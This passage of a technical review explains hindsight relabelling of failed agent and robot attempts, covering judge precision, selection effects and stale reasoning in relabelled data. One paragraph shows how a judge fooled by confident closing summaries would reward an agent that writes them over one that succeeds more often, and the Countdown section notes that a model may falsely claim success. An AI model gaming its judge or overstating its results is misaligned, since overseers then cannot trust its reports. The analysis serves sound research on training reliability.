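The second row controls for the amount of data. It uses the same 3,000 failures as AgentHER but does worse than training on successes alone, so extra data doesn't explain the gain by itself. Correct labels don't explain all of the gain, because adding failures labelled with random requests still beats training on successes alone by 2.6 points. The model may learn something about using websites from any attempt, whatever its label. Another 2.5 points depend on an extra training step, which teaches the model to prefer an attempt paired with its new request to the same attempt paired with the old one. Across four models and two benchmarks, AgentHER beat training on successes alone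 by 7.6 to 11.4 points.

### How reliable are the judges?

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared language-model judges with experts who had reviewed the same attempts by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. On 292 attempts from the same benchmark, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports higher precision, 77% to 89%, for newer judges that write out their verdicts, but these judges recognised only 35% to 65% of the real successes. Accepting a failure is worse than missing a success, because it teaches the agent something false rather than just wasting an example. The judges were also poor at spotting unintended side effects, so they may accept an attempt in which the agent did some damage along the way.

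Ding's pipeline seems to do much better, with a precision of 97%, but its judges had an easier task. Only 32% of the 292 attempts were successes, whereas about 85% of the proposed requests in Ding's sample were valid before any filtering, because a model had written them to fit the attempts. A judge that accepted every request in Ding's sample would have had a precision of about 85%.

A judge also needs access to the agent's steps. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted errors into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four categories of error left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these errors, but it flagged the matching error-free runs just as often because the text was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these errors and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

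The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on whether they favour some behaviours over others. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction f of failures and rejects a fraction m of successes. An approach that succeeds with probability p then earns an average reward of

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − m − f)p.

If the judge accepts a fraction f = 0.1 of failures and rejects a fraction m = 0.4 of successes, an agent that succeeds with probability p earns an average reward of 0.1 + 0.5p. Better approaches still earn more, so the agent learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If a confident closing summary raises f to 0.6, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and writes such summaries earns 0.6, while one that succeeds 80% of the time without them earns 0.5. Ding derives a limit on how much label noise AgentHER can tolerate, but assumes that the judge's errors are independent.

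The learner can avoid some of this risk by building the new request from parts it has already checked. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this for instructions with several constraints. Suppose a user wants a cheerful product description in French, in under 100 words, and the model's answer meets every requirement except the length limit. The method deletes the limit from the instruction and stores the answer as a success. Programs check constraints such as length and format, and a language model judges only those that need interpretation, such as tone.

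### Why a perfect judge would not be enough

Ding also states a proposition about a perfect judge, which accepts an attempt exactly when it is a valid demonstration of the request. Every accepted pair of request and attempt then lies in the *support* of an ideal policy, meaning that the policy would produce that attempt for that request with probability above zero. Ding calls this unbiasedness, but it is weaker than having a valid dataset, because support doesn't depend on how often each outcome appears.

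Suppose an online encyclopaedia has four articles. An agent can open one by searching for it, which always works, or by pressing a "random article" button. It presses the button in half its attempts, and the learner labels each attempt with the article that opened. All the labels are true, so a judge that checks only whether the labelled article opened will accept every attempt. A model that imitates this data will press the button half the time, whichever article the user wants, and will open the wrong one in 37.5% of its attempts.

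In this example, even the claim about support fails. An ideal agent would always search, so it would never produce an attempt that used the button. Ding argues in the proof that an accepted attempt must be in the support because an agent produced it, but this shows only that *some* policy produces it. To reject attempts that relied on luck, a stricter judge would need data on how often the button opens the wrong article, which a single record can't provide.

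Unreliable tools can cause the same problem. The rule-based version of the detector discards attempts that failed because of a tool error. If a tool works only half the time, the data can keep the calls that worked but lose many that failed, which makes the tool look more reliable than it is. Tool errors made up 25% of the failures Ding collected on ToolBench, a benchmark of online tools, compared with 4% on WebArena. Ding's experiments don't measure how much this matters.

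### When the agent's notes mention the old goal

Language-model agents usually write down some reasoning before each action. AgentHER replaces the request but leaves this text alone, and one of Ding's own examples shows the risk. A user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, wanted a list of their open issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them, and reported that there were 8, all recent. (It had apparently applied the filter the wrong way round, because the other three must have been the old ones.)

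The new request was for all the user's open issues, with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because all 11 issues had appeared in the record. But the agent's final answer still said there were 8 open issues and that none were old. A model that imitates this example will learn to filter a list for no reason and then give an incomplete answer.

The individual transitions are still valid, so Q-learning could learn from them that filtering was a poor choice. Imitation instead copies the filtering and all the reasoning. The text left over from the original request also makes the later states unusual, because an agent given the new request would rarely have remarks about old issues in its notes.

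One repair is to keep the actions and replace the reasoning. *EvoCUA* (2026) gives a language model the instruction and each recorded screen and action, and has it write the reasoning behind the action. Doing this after relabelling would remove references to the old goal and keep the transitions valid. But the model would also write a plausible justification for the unnecessary filter.

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the actions too. An agent explores a website without a set task, and a language model then writes an instruction that fits what the agent did. For each recorded page, another call to the model chooses a new action that suits the instruction. The resulting data works for imitation, which needs only a situation and a good action to copy. Q-learning can't use it, because the next recorded page resulted from the old action. If the model replaced "filter the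 list" with "open the first issue", the data would show that opening an issue produces a filtered list.

Relabelling may not require rewriting all the text. *WebClipper* (2026) shortens recorded web searches by deleting unhelpful steps, which can leave behind thoughts about a page whose visit was deleted. It rewrites a thought only if the step before it has changed. Relabelling could similarly rewrite only the thoughts that depend on the old request.

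### Relabelling a robot's failures during training

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* relabels failures while the robot is still learning. The robot makes eight attempts at the same instruction. If their average reward is below 0.8, the method picks one failed attempt at random and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model outputs "Nothing" if the robot didn't touch anything. Otherwise, it outputs a short instruction that describes what the robot did.

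In a second query, the model scores all eight attempts against the new instruction. It gives 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and 0.5 if it is unsure. The attempts have to share an instruction because GRPO learns by comparing them.

Scoring the whole group also reduces the selection effect. If the eight attempts were the random jumps onto four cells from the earlier example, only the jump that supplied the label would be certain to succeed. The other seven would each have a 25% chance, so the average success rate would be about 34%, much closer to the true 25% than the 100% produced by giving every jump its own label.

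The reward has two sources, which could break the rule that the same attempt and goal always receive the same reward. In simulation, the simulator scores the attempt against the original instruction, and the vision-language model scores it against the new one. If the model writes the original instruction again, the method uses the simulator's reward. But the comparison between the two instructions ignores only differences in capitals and punctuation, so a paraphrase could still receive a different score.

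The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option each reduced the gains. Paraphrasing the original instruction, rescoring the attempts without changing the instruction, and giving the attempts random rewards each helped only slightly. The clearest test showed that the instruction had to match the behaviour, at least for the task of closing a microwave. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups and left everything else unchanged, the robot's success rate fell from 94% to 0%.

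On simulated tasks, the method took 6 training steps to match the level where GRPO stopped improving after about 30, so it needed about a fifth as many attempts. The researchers also trained a physical robot arm to put a green container in a bowl. After 160 attempts, its success rate had risen from 0% to 56% with relabelling and to 22% with GRPO alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Before this training, the robot often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction was. GRPO treated these attempts only as failures, while relabelling turned them into correct examples of picking up the tape.

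The labels aren't always right. In one published example, the original instruction was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the model's new instruction was to pour the bottle's contents into the bowl. The second query can catch such mistakes, but the same model answers both queries and may misread the video both times.

### When the question already fixes the answer

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5 and 7, the target is 45, and a language model writes 2 + 5 × 7 = 37. Changing the target to 37 makes this a correct solution to a different puzzle. The relabelling is sound because the target is a free choice, like the target row in the bit-flipping task.

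A program should compute the achieved number from the expression, because the model may make a mistake or falsely claim success. If the model writes 2 + 5 × 7 = 45, copying 45 as the achieved number would store a false equation as a success.

Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 5 × 7?" and the model adds first and answers 49. Changing the expected answer to 49 would be wrong, because the question already fixes the answer at 37. The learner could instead change the question to "What is (2 + 5) × 7?", if the model's working fits the new version.

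Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, found another sound option for questions with fixed answers. They keep the question and change the accompanying instruction to match whether the answer was correct. A wrong answer of 49 then becomes, in effect, an example of answering incorrectly on request. On 12 reasoning tasks, this beat training only on correct answers by about 11 percentage points on average. A wrong answer gives little information about the right one, so the benefit probably comes from learning to tell the two instructions apart.

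Even when the change of target is valid, the model's written reasoning can still refer to the old goal. For example, it may have written "37 is too low, I need 45" before reaching an answer that now counts as correct. Giving the model the new puzzle and letting it start again avoids this.

### Running the agent again

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents that operate computers and call tools. A language model summarises a failed attempt and writes a new task that fits what the agent did. The agent then attempts the new task from the beginning, and a grader checks the result. About half of the failures lead to a success this way.

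The new attempt is a real sample of the new task. The goal is now fixed before the outcome, so the selection effect disappears. If the agent is told to open the article on volcanoes and presses the random button, it usually fails, and the failure goes into the data. The agent's reasoning refers to the new goal, and a customer in the conversation responds to the new request.

These advantages depend on keeping the failures, as BREW does. In an optional step of NNetNav, the agent makes two more attempts at each new instruction and the learner keeps the best of the three. This improves the examples for imitation but again favours lucky attempts.

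Running the agent again also uses up much of the computation that relabelling saves. In BREW, it increased the number of language-model calls needed to prepare the agent by about 40%. The environment must also allow a fresh start, which is easy for a test website but not for a real customer's account. And a newly written task has no existing program to check it, so the learner may still have to rely on a judge.

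BREW writes lessons from the attempts into a collection of documents that the agent consults later, instead of retraining the model. Adding the relabelled tasks raised the success rate from 56.8% to 61.7% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and from 59.1% to 62.5% on τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service conversations. Each benchmark supplied only 20 training tasks, so the gain on each came from about ten new tasks. The agent also got extra practice from the new attempts, so some of the improvement might have appeared if it had tried the original tasks again.
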